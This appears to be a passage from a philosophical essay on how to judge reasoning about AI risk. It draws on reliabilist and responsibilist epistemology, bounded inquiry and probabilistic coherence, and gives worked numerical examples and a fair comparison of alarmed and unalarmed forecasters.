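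Linda Zagzebski, in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), based her account on traits such as open-mindedness and intellectual courage. For her, a virtue combines a good motive with reliable success in achieving its aim, so whether someone fully has the virtue can again depend on the environment. She set a lower standard for justified belief, requiring only that someone with virtuous motives and a virtuous person's understanding of the situation might hold the belief in similar circumstances. Jason Baehr dropped the requirement of success in *The Inquiring Mind* (2011). He held that intellectual virtues make someone a better person because they involve caring about things like truth and understanding, and Renée could care about those as much as anyone.

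Baehr's version is the easiest to apply before outcomes are known, but we mainly learn about the person from it, and someone can care deeply about the truth and still be a poor guide to it. These three books were not about AI risk, but we can apply responsibilism to it by asking whether a reasoner has considered her method's assumptions, looked for signs that they fail, and sought feedback. The forecaster who trusts safety tests assumes that systems behave in use as they do in tests. She could compare the accidents so far with the test results, ask outside researchers to try tests that the developers have never used, and publish predictions for the next six months.

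Laurence BonJour used a similar idea of responsibility to argue against reliabilism in 1980. As Beddor retells it, a man called Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has never checked whether he has this power. One morning he believes, on a hunch, that the US president is in New York. BonJour called this belief irresponsible, and so unjustified, even though the process behind it is reliable. Goldman replied that Norman has evidence against his own hunch, because if he had such a power, he should have noticed signs of it by now. Beddor finds this reply plausible and contrasts Norman with a clairvoyant baby, who hasn't lived long enough for a lack of signs to be evidence against having the power.

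Nobody has had a chance to check hunches about the world in 2040, but a forecaster with a strong hunch about it can, unlike the baby, know how earlier experts did when they gave dates for human-level AI. Many of them were confident and wrong, which gives her a reason to doubt her hunch even if she has never made a mistake herself.

Goldman also suggested, more generally, that a belief loses its justification if the person could have used another reliable process that would have led her to give it up. He didn't count gathering new evidence as such a process, because a belief can be justified even when further research would overturn it. On this account, Goldman can fault a forecaster who has read about a serious accident and ignores it, but not one who never looks for accident reports. A responsibilist can fault both.

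Goldman's account also has the opposite problem of faulting people who have done nothing wrong. Beddor imagines Harry, who sees a tree in good light. Harry is very good at predicting what Peter Unger, a philosopher who defended scepticism in 1975, would advise. If Harry thought about Unger, he would predict that Unger would tell him to suspend judgement, and he would do so. Harry could have used this reliable process, but he has no good reason to, and he seems justified in believing that the tree is there. Similarly, being able to predict what a famous pessimist or optimist would say about an AI system is no reason to change one's mind about it, unless one also has a reason to think that this person is right.

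### How much checking is enough?

A reasoner can't check everything, so a standard for inquiry should also tell her when to stop. *Inquiry Under Bounds* (Thorstad 2024) takes up Herbert Simon's view that a theory of bounded rationality should be about how to inquire. Thorstad asks how people should settle what to believe or prefer, whereas other theories begin by asking what they should believe or prefer. In *Inquiry under bounds* on the Brains Blog, he treats inquiry like any other activity, as right when it promotes the most value.

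If that means the value an inquiry turns out to have, we again need to know the outcome. It is easier to apply if we use the value that an inquirer can expect from what she knows. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that safety tests no longer predict how AI systems behave, and that relying on them would then cause a loss of 100. Her expected loss is 20. A check that costs 5 would reveal the problem 60% of the time, in which case she could avoid the loss. With the check, her expected cost is

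5 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 13

so it is worth doing. A second, independent check of the same kind would save another 4.8 and cost 5, so she should stop after one. If the possible loss were 1,000, the second check would save 48 and be well worth its cost. When the stakes are high, as they are with AI, responsible people should therefore check for longer, though the official's 20% is an estimate that may itself be poor.

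Good inquiry can also end in a bad conclusion. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, discusses cases in which rational deliberation seems to lead people to act irrationally. Some philosophers respond by judging the act by the quality of the deliberation. Thorstad prefers to assess the deliberation and the act separately. A critic could then say that a forecaster investigated well but still believes something her evidence doesn't support.

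In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout defend strategic reliabilism, the view that people reason excellently when they use their limited effort efficiently, on important problems, with strategies that are reliable across a wide range of environments. For judging reasoning in a new environment, this standard is better than success in one familiar environment, because a strategy that has worked in many environments has at least been tested on change. But its record still covers only environments that people have already encountered.

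Bishop and Trout also explain how diligence can do harm. The psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that predicts whether a certain man will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns that the man has just broken his leg should overrule the formula. But Bishop and Trout point out that people too often think they have found such an exception. When experts see a good statistical rule's prediction and are free to depart from it, they often end up less accurate than the rule alone.

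Suppose a rule is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A conscientious reasoner looks for signs that the rule doesn't fit a case, and overrules it in 20 cases. If the rule was wrong in 8 of those and right in the other 12, her accuracy falls to 76%. Overruling the rule improves her accuracy only if more than half of her corrections are right. Claims that AI is different from every earlier technology, or that one kind of AI system is exempt from the usual problems, are claims to have found a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overruling a generally reliable rule in a particular case.

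A reliabilist can therefore reply that checking for fit is itself a process that deserves trust only if it is reliable. This seems right, and it makes responsibilism less independent of reliabilism than it first appears, because we value careful inquiry largely because we expect it to lead to the truth more often than carelessness does. The reply also raises the original problem again for the checking itself, since nobody knows how well people will recognise misfit in a world with transformative AI.

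Methods for checking whether a rule still applies may be easier to judge than the rule itself. A rule for predicting AI accidents has no track record in the new environment, but people have had to judge whether old rules still applied after many earlier changes, such as migrations, epidemics and new financial regulations. Researchers could study which methods of checking worked across those cases. They would still have to assume that the next change resembles past ones in whatever made those methods work, but that assumption is weaker than assuming that the old rules will still work.

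### Alarmed and unalarmed reasoners

Suppose one person expects advanced AI systems to escape human control, and another expects people to fix AI problems as they appear. Both are reasoning about an environment nobody has experienced, so a fair critic should ask them the same questions.

The alarmed reasoner assumes that capable systems will pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and that people will fail to notice or stop them. The unalarmed reasoner assumes that failures will start small enough for people to learn from, and that people will have time to respond. Each should be able to name these assumptions and give reasons for them beyond a frightening story or earlier technologies that turned out well.

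It is harder to say what would count as a sign of misfit. An alarmed reasoner who treats every accident as proof of danger, and every year without accidents as proof that the systems are hiding something, has put herself in Gosse's position. So has an unalarmed one who treats years without accidents as proof of safety and every accident as a teething problem. Probability theory rules out both habits. If D stands for disaster and m for seeing AI systems misbehave this year, then

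P(D) = P(m) · P(D | m) + P(not m) · P(D | not m)

Suppose someone gives disaster a probability of 30% and misbehaviour this year a probability of 40%. If seeing misbehaviour would raise her estimate of disaster to 45%, seeing none must lower it to 20%. The drop can be small if she thinks the absence of misbehaviour is weak evidence, but her estimate can't rise in both cases. Like other rules of coherence, this one doesn't determine what her first estimate should be.

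Critics also sometimes demand a track record from one side only. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting either AI catastrophes or safe transitions to transformative AI. Both sides can have a record on nearer questions and a willingness to be tested on them. *AI 2027* deserves credit for its checkable predictions and for the later report that progress had been slower than its scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for naming the stages that they expect to slow AI down, so that others can check whether they still do. This good conduct doesn't show that either long-range forecast is right.

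The questions apply to beliefs, and people can agree on a policy without sharing the same beliefs. Someone who gives disaster a 5% chance may support strict controls because the loss would be so large. She should weigh the harm from delaying useful technology just as carefully, and an opponent of controls should weigh the chance that a mistake will be irreversible. If the two still disagree after answering the same questions, they could each write down what they expect AI systems to do in the coming year and what result would change their minds.
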